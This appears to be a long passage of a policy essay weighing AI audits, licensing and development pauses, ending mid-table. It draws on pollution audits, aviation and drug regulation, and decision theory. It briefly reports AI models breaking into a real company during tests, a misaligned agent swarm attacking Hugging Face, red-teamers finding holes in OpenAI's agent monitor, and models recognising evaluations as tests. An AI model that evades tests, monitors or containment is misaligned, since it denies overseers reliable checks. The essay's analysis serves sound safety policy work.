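The best evidence on auditor independence comes from pollution audits in India. The state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to have their pollution audited every year by auditors the plants chose and paid. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe a two-year experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator on 473 plants.

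About half of the plants, picked at random, carried on as before. For the others, the researchers changed the auditors' incentives in several ways at once. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund instead of letting the plants pay them. They had other people repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for being accurate.

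The old system was close to worthless. Auditors reported that 7% of the plants in the unchanged group exceeded the particulate limit, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Even if every reported violation was genuine, auditors reported at most 12% of the real ones. The false readings tended to cluster just under the legal limit, which would be unusual if they were honest mistakes.

Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Audit firms that worked in both groups at the same time reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people. In response, plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Making checks more honest apparently did more good than making them more frequent. In a related experiment published in 2018, the same four economists doubled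 the rate of government inspections, and plants became only slightly more compliant.

So an audit regime with very poor detection power can improve a great deal within two years, which counts against treating premise 3 as permanent. But the researchers made all their changes at once, so they could not tell how much each one contributed. A government that copied only the cheapest part might see much less improvement.

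METR already avoids the most obvious fault of the old system because it is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it reviews, though they give it free use of their models. It announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it does not need Anthropic's money. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff would get access like that of employees. Its criteria for evaluators include holding no equity in Anthropic and not depending on it financially or operationally.

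But Anthropic chose METR, and METR depends on companies continuing to give it access. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect that access. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and standard contract terms so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor.

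Random assignment of auditors would be harder to copy, because few organisations can audit a frontier developer at all. Repeat measurements are a bigger problem, because a second probe in a chimney can show within the hour whether an auditor lied, but there is no such test for an auditor's opinion that a model is unlikely to deceive its users. Giving auditors models with planted faults is probably the nearest equivalent, and it would test their honesty as well as their skill.

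### Power to act on a finding

The Boeing 737 MAX passed passenger aviation's safety certification, perhaps the most admired system of its kind in the world. Its new software, called MCAS, could push the nose down without the pilots' input and relied on a single sensor at a time. In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and all 189 people on board died. The same thing happened in Ethiopia the following March, killing 157 more people.

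All three conditions failed. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, and key officials at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not know. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. A US House committee, which published its investigation in 2020, obtained a 2016 survey in which 39% of responding employees doing this work had perceived undue pressure.

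The third failure is the only one that better tests could not have prevented. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fault, if left alone, could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It could legally have grounded the aircraft that day, but it warned pilots and let the planes fly while Boeing worked on a repair. It grounded them only after the second crash, when China and the European Union had already done so.

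Commercial flying has become much safer under a system of delegated, imperfect checks, so the system's failures don't show that certification doesn't work. In *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated that a passenger boarding a commercial flight between 2018 and 2022 had about a one in 13.7 million chance worldwide of being killed by an accident or attack, compared with about one in 350,000 between 1968 and 1977. The later period includes both MAX crashes.

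Much of this may not carry over to AI. Investigators can examine almost every serious crash, and the same types of aircraft make millions of flights, so regulators find out when a certificate was wrong. Aviation built its record over decades by correcting those mistakes. AI auditors have had a few years and a handful of incidents to learn from, and the systems they audit are out of date within months.

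They also have much less power than the FAA did. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automating AI research and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR objected to how Anthropic had interpreted a small staff survey. METR could publish that verdict but could not require Anthropic to redo the work. The same weakness appeared when one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI later said it had fixed the ones that affected its live systems, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR had not verified this.

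### Licences and the default answer

A licence adds the power that an audit lacks. It does not improve the evidence, but it can change what happens when the evidence is inconclusive, which may be most of the time for AI.

Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 systems are dangerous, and that auditors reach no firm conclusion about half of the dangerous systems and half of the safe ones. Among the rest, they catch 80% of the dangerous systems and wrongly flag 10% of the safe ones.

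| Rule | Dangerous systems that go ahead | Safe systems that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Permit unless auditors find danger | 60 | 855 |
| Refuse unless auditors find safety | 10 | 405 |
| Pause everything, with full compliance | 0 | 0 |

The auditors are equally accurate in the first and second rows. Refusal by default stops 50 more dangerous systems, but also 450 more safe ones. If the auditors were unsure about every system, refusal by default would stop them all, which would amount to a pause until somebody proved a system safe.

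American drug law used to follow a rule like the first. Before 1962, a company could sell a new medicine 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. In 1960 the agency received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept sending it back because she found the evidence of safety inadequate, though she did not know that the drug caused severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 babies, very few of them in the United States, and Congress then required companies to get explicit approval before selling a new drug. Kelsey's refusal protected people from a danger that nobody had yet identified, and a rule requiring proof of harm could not have done that.

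This complicates the argument about discounting, because unproven detection power counts against an audit that lets work continue when in doubt, but much less against a licence that stops it. Refusal by default does not help with the other 10 dangerous systems, however, because the auditors were confident and wrong about them. Regulators made the same kind of mistake when they certified the 737 MAX. The more often regulators refuse licences, the less clear it is that licensing is milder than a pause, though it still lets a developer that can prove its case go ahead while the others wait.

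Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would bring a rule of this sort to AI. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the bill would set up a regulator in the US Department of Commerce and require approval before a company releases an advanced model. It had not become law by early December 2026. The more proof the regulator demanded, the closer the bill would come to a pause. The regulator would approve nearly every model if it accepted clean test results, but might approve none for years if it required a demonstration that the model could not escape control.

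A model's release triggers the bill's requirements, but the model can do harm before then. METR argued in January 2025 that testing before deployment is not an adequate way to manage AI risk. One of the models that broke into a real company during Anthropic's tests was an internal research model. Developers also use unreleased models to help build the next generation, a practice METR examined as part of its work at Anthropic. A development licence would cover these cases, but the regulator would have to judge a model that does not exist yet.

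### Westover's case against pacing by safety case

Some people in the industry want to combine these pieces. A developer would have to convince outside auditors that its model is safe, and if it failed, it would have to halt development until it had answered their objections. Westover (2026) argues against this idea from the position of those who want AI to slow down, in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project.

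Westover argues that it would be a mistake to rely on an audit of whether deploying a given model would directly cause harm, even if the audit were always right. A thief could steal a company's algorithms and build something dangerous with them, even if the company never deployed anything harmful. Waiting until the last moment to stop also leaves no room for error. Westover compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, without being sure how good the brakes are. A late, unscheduled stop would leave other countries little time to agree to join in, whereas a company that slows down today proves it is serious. And if deploying models gets a company into trouble, it has a reason to keep them internal and avoid the riskier tests, so the public would know less about what they can do.

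A better-designed scheme would address much of this. A safety case can cover more than deployment. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine theft and internal use as well, and a regulator could make the risky tests a condition of the licence. To deal with the cliff, Stelling and colleagues recommend that companies set their thresholds with a safety margin. But somebody has to decide how wide the margin should be, and any particular number would be hard to defend when abilities are growing this fast.

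Westover's second argument is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on judgment to assess long, confusing cases, under enormous pressure to let work continue. He expects companies to carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval".

A test called TASTE gives some idea of how good that judgment might be. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked people and AI models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs that experts had already labelled. They estimated that humans would agree with the labels 77% of the time. The best model scored 60%, and guessing would score that high about 4% of the time. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 with three newer models. Two scored near chance and one scored below it.

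This should discourage a regulator who hoped to hand the reading to AI. The human figure is better, and if three reviewers were each right 77% of the time and erred independently, their majority verdict would be right about 87% of the time. But the labels are themselves expert opinions, and reviewers from the same small field are unlikely to err independently. Picking the better of two research plans is also a different task from deciding whether a finished system is safe enough. A safety case comes with evidence, which might make it easier to judge, but its author has a strong interest in getting it approved.

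The best reply to Westover is that his premise supports the opposite conclusion. If nobody can make a compelling safety case, an honest reviewer has to refuse, and pacing by safety case becomes the slowdown he wants. His objection is therefore a prediction that reviewers will give in. The evidence from Gujarat offers some hope, because auditors there became far more honest once the plants stopped choosing and paying them. The FAA is a reason to worry, because it had the power, the estimate and a recent crash, and still let the planes fly.

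Westover also lists, as a lesser concern, that safety cases might stop work for too long and let an adversary get ahead. This is compatible with the opposite fear, that they will stop nothing, because an unreliable check can fail in both directions.

He would prefer blunt rules that don't require anyone to judge whether a model is dangerous. Companies might have to wait six months before using a new model for AI research, or keep their spending on computing power for such research below a fixed cap. Inspectors would find these rules easier to apply than a safety case, but they would still need access to the company's internal information. To enforce the cap, they would need to know how a developer divides its computing power, a check similar to the one Anthropic dropped halfway through METR's visit.

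## Irreversibility and residual risk

Tests, audits and licences will all let some dangerous systems through. Governments accept such residual risks from cars, medicines and power stations. Premise 4 of the argument for discounting audits, that a missed danger may be irreversible, is a reason to be stricter with AI.

### Irreversible harm and catastrophic harm

In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. He distinguishes two meanings that are more useful. Environmental economists call a step irreversible when it removes choices that people may want later, and they call the value of keeping those choices "option value". Writers on environmental ethics are more concerned with the loss of things that nothing could replace, such as a species. In *Irreversibility*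 (2010), Sunstein applies the same distinction to medicine and public health.

A harm can be irreversible without being large, and vice versa, so Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) proposes one principle for irreversible harms and another for catastrophic ones. Under the first, regulators who don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. Under the second, regulators facing a possible catastrophe should take special precautions against the worst case, partly because people tend to underestimate the expected harm from catastrophes.

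Irreversibility and severity are separate. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can never recall the copies, even if the model is harmless. Amodei (2026) worries in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but people could eventually rebuild after such a disaster. Human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI would be both catastrophic and irreversible, and premise 4 is about harms like these.

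### Learning from failures

Most industries can tolerate imperfect checks because they learn from their failures. Nobody could undo the two 737 MAX crashes, but engineers and regulators were still there to correct the mistake.

Suppose AI developers build one dangerous system a year and auditors catch 90% of them. Over ten years the auditors will miss one on average. If society can recover from the damage, the auditors can study the miss and do better next time. But if any miss would kill everyone, the chance of surviving the ten years is 0.9^10, or about 35%. To raise that to 99%, auditors would have to catch 99.9% of dangerous systems, and they couldn't learn from a miss.

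Assuming that every miss is fatal is far too pessimistic, because models with serious faults have already passed their tests and done only limited damage. If one miss in a hundred were fatal, catching 90% of dangerous systems would be enough to give humanity a 99% chance of surviving the decade, and nearly all the misses would serve as warnings.

Much therefore depends on whether small failures will come before an unrecoverable one, and how long before. Amodei treats the break-in at Hugging Face as an early warning. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he thinks an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could have caused a catastrophe. The warning is some evidence that AI developers can learn by trial and error, but if Amodei is right about how fast capabilities are growing, they may have only months to act on it.

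### What waiting is worth

In 1974 two papers showed independently why irreversible choices deserve extra caution. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when the development could not be undone. Claude Henry, in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, showed that people who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will make irreversible choices too often. Both papers concluded that if better information will arrive later, keeping the choice open has a value that comparing averages leaves out.

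Suppose going ahead with an AI system yields +10 if the system is safe, which has a probability of 0.9, and −50 if it is dangerous. The expected payoff of going ahead is 9 − 5 = 4. A government could instead wait, which lowers the payoff by 1 but gives it a probability *q* of learning whether the system is safe.

If the government waits and learns the truth, it goes ahead only if the system is safe, which is worth 9 on average. If it learns nothing, it goes ahead anyway and gets 4. Waiting also subtracts 1, so if *q* is the chance of learning the truth, waiting is worth 9*q* + 4(1 − *q*) − 1, or 3 + 5*q*. This is more than the 4 it would get by going ahead immediately only if *q* is greater than 0.2. If the chance is 50%, waiting is worth 5.5 and the government should wait. If the chance is 10%, waiting is worth 3.5 and the government should go ahead, although the danger is just as great.

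Irreversibility also matters. If the government could switch off a dangerous system soon after it went wrong, limiting the loss to 10, going ahead would be worth 8 and waiting would be worth 7 + *q*. Waiting could then at best match going ahead.

To add audits to this example, suppose auditors can check the system without delay, at negligible cost and with no false alarms, and that they catch a share *s* of dangerous systems. Going ahead only if the system passes is then worth 4 + 5*s*. If a pause would raise the share caught to *t*, waiting for the better audit is worth 3 + 5*t*. The pause is better only if it raises that share by more than 20 percentage points.

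Showing that audits are unreliable is not enough to justify waiting for better ones. If auditors catch 40% of dangerous systems today and would catch 50% after a pause, the government should still go ahead with today's audit. Supporters of a pause also have to show that audits would improve enough during it, or that the danger is too great to proceed even if a system passes an audit.

The improvement needed to justify waiting is smaller when more is at stake. If the loss were 500 instead of 50, just over two percentage points would be enough. But the government would then have to keep the system off the market, even if it passed the audit, until auditors could catch at least 82% of dangerous systems. A pause would be useful only if it helped them reach that standard.

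The example also assumes that people learn by waiting. Arrow and Fisher could reasonably assume that ecologists would learn more about a valley while it stayed wild, but during an AI pause nobody could study the models that developers were not allowed to build.

### Amodei on the use of extra time

When people first called for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense because no one could do much with the extra time. That year's models could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. Slowing down to study how to align them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He believes slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it bought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities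 and researchers used that time well.

In terms of the example, Amodei thinks *q* was too low in 2023 and is high enough now. There is evidence for the second claim, since Anthropic learned something important from its simulated exercise with Mythos 5, and the exercise would have been pointless with a model that could not hack.

The first half is less convincing. Amodei also wants more time for public deliberation about AI, and that time would have been useful in 2023 as well. Governments could have used it to draft audit laws and train inspectors. His comparison with bacteria could also be repeated every year to put off a pause indefinitely, since next year's models will presumably make this year's look primitive.

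In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers have a system that is ready to become artificial general intelligence (AGI), because researchers can then study that system and use it in their work. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, after which the easier problems run out. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully.

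Bostrom's models assume that any catastrophe happens when somebody launches the system. But an unreleased research model broke into a real company during Anthropic's tests. If a much more capable system could escape in the same way, the period after it is built but before it is launched might be as dangerous as the launch, and the best time to pause would be earlier than his models imply.

People who agree that time is useful now still disagree about how much they need. In a second essay, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He does not believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent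 AI.

Anthropic's first step is much smaller than either of these. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future AI more capable. Amodei describes this as an experiment. Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had previously complained that Amodei wanted to slow to 50 when the only safe thing was to stop, and he now thinks 85 would have been a fairer figure. The comparison works if nobody can see the edge, but a driver who stops in fog also needs some reason to expect it to lift. Two weeks might be enough to catch an obvious fault in a new model, but it seems too short to solve a difficult research problem.

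### When the safety argument is wrong

A developer could avoid all this by showing that the chance of irreversible harm is negligible. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains why people should be suspicious of such claims. Experts who calculate a tiny probability of disaster are assuming that their argument is sound, and the chance that they have made a mistake may be much larger than the risk they have calculated.

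Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the argument being sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, so the overall risk is about a thousand times higher than the report's figure. Even someone 90% sure that Ord and colleagues were wrong about this, and that people should take such reports at face value, would have to raise the estimate to about one in ten million.

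Assuming that only one report in a thousand is flawed may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal's papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. They also discuss a safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator. Physicists had put the chance that it would produce a form of matter able to consume the Earth at less than two in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument had a 0.3% chance of being wrong somewhere.

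The safety argument turned out to have a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that the Earth and other bodies had survived natural collisions of the same kind. In 2005, five years after the collider started running, Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark pointed out that observers can only live on a planet that has survived, so we would see the Earth intact even if most planets had been destroyed. Their corrected estimate of the risk was less than one in a trillion, even lower than the original. The mistake was therefore harmless, but nobody knew that when the collider was switched on.

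*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) raises the same problem for courts assessing dangerous experiments. It reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, a more powerful machine near Geneva, would cause a black-hole disaster. When the estimate is that small, practically all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the calculation is wrong. A judge assessing the danger should therefore ask how carefully others have checked the calculation.

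Suppose an AI developer submits a safety case in which it estimates the risk of catastrophe at one in a million. If there is a 1% chance that the case is flawed, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is about one in 10,000. A regulator who wants the risk below one in 100,000 should refuse approval, even though the developer's estimate is ten times lower than that limit.

The correction makes much less difference when the estimated risk is not tiny. If a safety case puts the risk at 1%, and a flaw in it would raise the risk to 10%, a 1% chance of a flaw brings the total only to 1.09%. Many people who warn about AI put the danger at several per cent or more, so they don't need this argument. It matters most if developers start to claim near certainty that their systems are safe. It also applies in reverse to anybody who is 99.9% sure that AI will kill everyone, since a flaw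 in their reasoning would probably mean the risk is lower.

Ord and colleagues recommend adding a second, independent safety argument. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. Mangano and a colleague did something similar for the Large Hadron Collider by giving three arguments, each of which would still apply if the one before it failed.

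### The demand for zero risk

This reasoning seems to ban everything, because no safety argument is certain to be free of mistakes. Ord and colleagues consider the objection that somebody might destroy the world by dropping a pencil. They reply that nobody can think of a way for this to happen, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two risks cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the worry about tiny probabilities is irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Those probabilities are rough and don't come from large statistical trials, but the same was true of the ones available to the engineers who warned NASA against launching the space shuttle *Challenger*.

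These replies answer the charge that caution about AI would ban pencils. They do not help a government that rejects audits merely because audits leave some risk. EU judges have rejected zero risk as a standard. In 1998 the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster, because resistant bacteria might spread from animals to people. Pfizer, the only manufacturer, sued. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (case T-13/99, 2002), the EU's Court of First Instance held that the authorities could not rely on a purely hypothetical risk. They also could not insist on "zero risk", because nobody can prove scientifically that an additive will never do harm.

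The court still upheld the ban against Pfizer's challenge because the authorities had enough scientific evidence of a real risk, though not proof of it. It did so even though the EU's own scientific committee had found no immediate danger to public health. A government that followed this ruling could not reject AI audits just because they might miss something, but it could if it had evidence that dangerous systems were getting through and had decided that the remaining risk was too high. France was allowed to aim for a complete halt to the spread of asbestos risks, but it had evidence from decades of deaths.

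A demand for zero risk would rule out a pause as well. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the strongest form of the precautionary principle is "literally paralyzing", because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk. During a pause, people could still misuse the models they already had, and some developers might carry on in secret. A pause could also delay cures that later models would have helped to find, and people could die as a result.

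### Deaths during a delay

Amodei asks the industry to slow down, but in the same essay he mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He also writes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, a delay would cause irreversible harm, because people would die of diseases that AI could have cured.

Bostrom builds his paper around this point, noting that about 170,000 people die every day. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live, and superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by keeping everybody as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching it immediately would then give people longer lives on average than never launching it, if the chance of killing everyone was below 97%. That limit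 would fall to 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years.

Bostrom also calculates how long to wait before launching. Suppose safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by 20% a year. By his formula, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 10%, which takes a little over three years if it starts at 20% and a little over seven if it starts at 50%. Waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths in the meantime if research progresses very slowly, and a short wait is enough if it progresses very quickly. Waiting is therefore sometimes the better choice even in a model designed to count the harm of delay, and as in the earlier example, the answer depends on what people achieve in the meantime.

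Many readers will find it hard to accept a 10% chance of extinction as the best available outcome. That conclusion follows from counting only the interests of people alive today. Bostrom told a reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he would not argue that this is the correct moral stance or the one he would endorse overall. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the position he finds in the paper "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Someone who also cares about future generations would wait much longer, because extinction would prevent all of them from existing, whereas most of them would lose little from a few years' delay. Waiting is also dangerous on this view, since other disasters could strike in the meantime. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) found that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity.

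The number of deaths from a pause would also depend on what it covered. If governments let researchers keep using existing models and specialised medical AI, a pause would delay only the cures that needed better AI. Long clinical trials would not shorten that delay. If a pause set back a drug's discovery by eighteen months, the drug would reach patients eighteen months later, even if testing took eight years.

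If the government aims to save as many lives as possible, every death caused by delay makes the pause less effective, and audits may be equally good or better. If its sole aim is to prevent an AI catastrophe, these deaths count only at the balancing step.

### Pauses that never end

Waiting keeps a choice open only if people can go ahead later. Bostrom fears that a short moratorium could become permanent. He compares humanity to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but always decides to wait another minute. Even if everyone were rational, the people in charge might always be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades. By the time they grew old, a new generation with the same preference would be in charge.

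wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, gives an economic reason for the same fear. Rapid AI progress depends on enormous investment, and investors are easily frightened. A pause would probably cause an "AI winter", after which developers would have to rely on the gradual improvement of computer chips. Bostrom also lists the opposite danger, that chips and algorithms would keep improving during the pause and AI would then advance explosively when it ended. A government should take both possibilities seriously, but they can't both be likely.

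In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) describes the risk that AI development would not restart for an extremely long time after a pause as low. She compares people who worry about this to someone on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. She thinks people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as wonderful as its supporters believe. She also asks why the present generation should sacrifice so much to keep the decision in its own hands, as if later generations would be less able to act. In her view, the harm from regulating too much is tiny compared with the harm from regulating too little.

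Grace's reply is a convincing answer to the fear that humanity would give up AI forever. Even wolajacy expects chips to keep improving, which would make it cheaper to restart AI development. The reply is less convincing as an answer to the fear of a very long delay, because most people who are now 70 would die before a thirty-year pause ended.

In the earlier example, suppose the pause has a probability *c* of never ending, in which case the government bears the losses from waiting and gains nothing. If the government has an even chance of learning the truth during the pause, waiting is better than going ahead unless *c* is above 23%. If the chance of learning the truth is only 30%, that threshold falls to 9%. A smaller risk of permanence is therefore enough to rule out a pause when the government is less likely to learn the truth during it.

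Governments and companies can also design pauses to be temporary. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) defends a plan in which one company stops capability research and moves the staff to alignment and product work, then resumes training if its rivals do not stop too. Such a pause is unlikely to become permanent because a single uncooperative rival is enough to end it, but it might therefore end before the researchers have learned anything.

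## Ways to discount an uncertain measure

A pause that any rival can end may fail to prevent a catastrophe, just as an audit may miss a dangerous system. Premise 2 of the argument for discounting audits is that a measure's effectiveness includes how sure a government can be that it works. Estimating the effectiveness of both measures numerically shows how much uncertainty about an audit regime's performance reduces its effectiveness, and whether the reduction is enough to make a pause necessary.

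### Scoring both measures on one scale

Suppose developers will build one dangerous system in the next two years unless something stops them. Let *s* be the detection power of the audits, *e* the probability that a government halts a system once auditors flag it, and *c* the probability that a pause holds for the two years. Audits prevent the harm with probability *s* × *e*, and a pause prevents it with probability *c*. Audits are at least as reliable as a pause if *s* × *e* ≥ *c*.

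Suppose an evaluation catches 90% of dangerous systems when it works properly. There is a 20% chance that it has a hidden flaw, perhaps because models recognise it as a test, in which case it catches only 20%. Its average detection power is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.76. If the government acts on 95% of findings, *s* × *e* is about 0.72. Audits are then slightly more reliable than a pause with a 70% chance of holding, but less reliable than one with an 80% chance. These numbers are invented, and only evidence about real pauses could show whether 70% or 80% is the more realistic value of *c*.

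The estimate of the audits' reliability is already much lower because of the possible flaw. If the government knew that the evaluation worked properly, *s* × *e* would be 0.855, and audits would be more reliable than either pause. The strong form of premise 2 would discount the audits further.

If the government halted only 60% of the systems that auditors flagged, even a perfect evaluation would be less reliable than a pause with a 70% chance of holding.

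This comparison covers only how often each measure prevents the harm. The losses from stopping safe systems belong in the balancing step. The comparison also leaves out deterrence. Plants in Gujarat polluted less once their auditors became more honest, and AI developers who expect to be caught might take more care too. It treats a pause as either holding or failing, but a pause that a few companies break could still delay the danger. It also assumes that *s* and *e* are unrelated. In practice, the systems that are hardest to detect probably leave the weakest evidence, which a government is less likely to act on.

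Using a single value of *s* is another simplification, because tests usually detect a large danger more easily than a small one. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, rank dangers by severity and let test sensitivity vary with severity. In their model, testers report the highest level of danger that any test reveals, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

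If the sensitivity is a constant *r* per unit of severity, the chance of noticing that a system has crossed a danger threshold is 1 − exp(−*r* × *d*), where *d* is how far past the threshold the system is. With *r* = 1, testers notice 63% of systems one unit past the threshold, 90% of those 2.3 units past, and almost none that have only just crossed it. Detection power of 90% may therefore apply only to systems well past the threshold. Bova and colleagues recommend spreading money between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers, which limits how late testers can notice a danger.

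### Four rules for the same evaluation

The simplest rule is to use the mean. The evaluation has a 24% chance of missing the system, and a miss does the same harm whether or not a hidden flaw caused it. Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, argues that logical consistency requires the mean for any decision that people must make without further information. He rejects the median, which some had suggested. The median detection power here is 0.9, so a government that used it would ignore the flaw.

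The main objection is that the mean ignores how good the evidence is. If researchers had tested another evaluation on thousands of planted faults and found that it caught 76% of them, it would get the same score as this one, whose 20% chance of a flaw is somebody's judgment. A small change in that judgment could also reverse the verdict. Against a pause with a 70% chance of holding, audits score higher only if the chance of a flaw is below about 23%, and few experts could reliably tell a 20% chance of a hidden flaw from a 25% chance.

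Engineers often use a lower confidence bound instead, a value that the true detection power very probably exceeds. NASA requires methods for finding flaws in hardware to show a detection rate above 90% with 95% confidence. The standard demonstration uses 29 flawed specimens. An auditor who finds 29 out of 29 planted faults in AI models earns the same assurance as an inspector who finds every flaw in that demonstration. The argument for this rule is that anyone who wants to rely on a check has to produce evidence for it, and more evidence earns a better score.

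However, the rule rejects many good checks. An inspector who really catches 95% of flaws would find all 29 only about 23% of the time. NASA (2015) reports that critical aerospace uses have historically required a detection rate of at least 97.8%, with a lower bound above 90%.

The result also depends on how much confidence the government demands. At 95% confidence, the bound in the AI example is 0.2, because the evaluation has a 20% chance of being no better than that. At 80% confidence, the bound is 0.9, which is higher than the mean. A government that asked for 80% confidence would be ignoring the flaw, even though it might feel cautious.

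A government could also assume the worst, that the evaluation has the flaw, in which case *s* × *e* is only 0.19. The argument for doing so is that nobody can defend the 20% estimate, and a wrong guess could be fatal.

*Decision under Uncertainty* (Hill, 2018) describes a less drastic version, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler developed in 1989. The government considers a range of reasonable probabilities and judges each option by its expected result under the least favourable probability. If experts put the chance of a flaw between 10% and 40%, *s* × *e* ranges from 0.59 to 0.79, and the government uses 0.59.

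Hill also covers objections to this rule. Suppose someone knows nothing about the mix of black and white balls in an urn and treats every mix as possible. Under the rule, they would rather bet on drawing black from another urn in which only one ball in a hundred is black. Such caution seems extreme. They could avoid it by considering a narrower range of mixes, but nobody else could then tell whether the range reflected evidence or a tolerance for uncertainty. This is a problem for public decisions, in which experts are supposed to supply the facts and politicians the values. If an expert reports that the chance of a flaw is "10% to 40%", that range may partly reflect the expert's own view of how cautious the government should be.

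A worst-case rule also has to apply to the pause. If the worst case for a pause is that nobody obeys it, then *c* is zero and audits rank higher, with 0.19.

The remaining rule allows for ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown probabilities. Daniel Ellsberg described it in 1961 with two urns that contain only black and white balls. Half the balls in one urn are black, and nobody knows the mix in the other. Many people prefer to bet on the known urn whichever colour wins. No single set of probabilities can explain these choices, because anyone who thinks a black ball is less likely from the unknown urn should think a white one is more likely, and should choose that urn when white wins.

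Some economists build this dislike into the calculation. *Model Uncertainty* (Marinacci, 2015) discusses methods that score an option under each possible account of how the world works and then combine the scores. These methods treat attitudes to chance separately from attitudes to not knowing which account is true. One way to combine the scores is to average their square roots and square the result, which penalises a wide spread. The evaluation scores 0.855 without the flaw and 0.19 with it, so the result is (0.8 × √0.855 + 0.2 × √0.19)², or about 0.68. A pause with a known 70% chance of holding would narrowly beat that.

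This rule is attractive because it responds to poor evidence without treating the flaw as certain. But following it means accepting more catastrophes on average. If 1,000 countries faced this choice, each with its own independent chance of a flaw, about 278 would suffer the catastrophe with audits and 300 with the pause. Hill also cites critics who argue that any departure from the standard theory leads to bad choices in a series of decisions. And people don't always prefer the known urn, since they tend to bet on the unknown one when the balls can be any of ten colours instead of two.

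| Rule | Score for audits | Against a 70% pause | Against an 80% pause |
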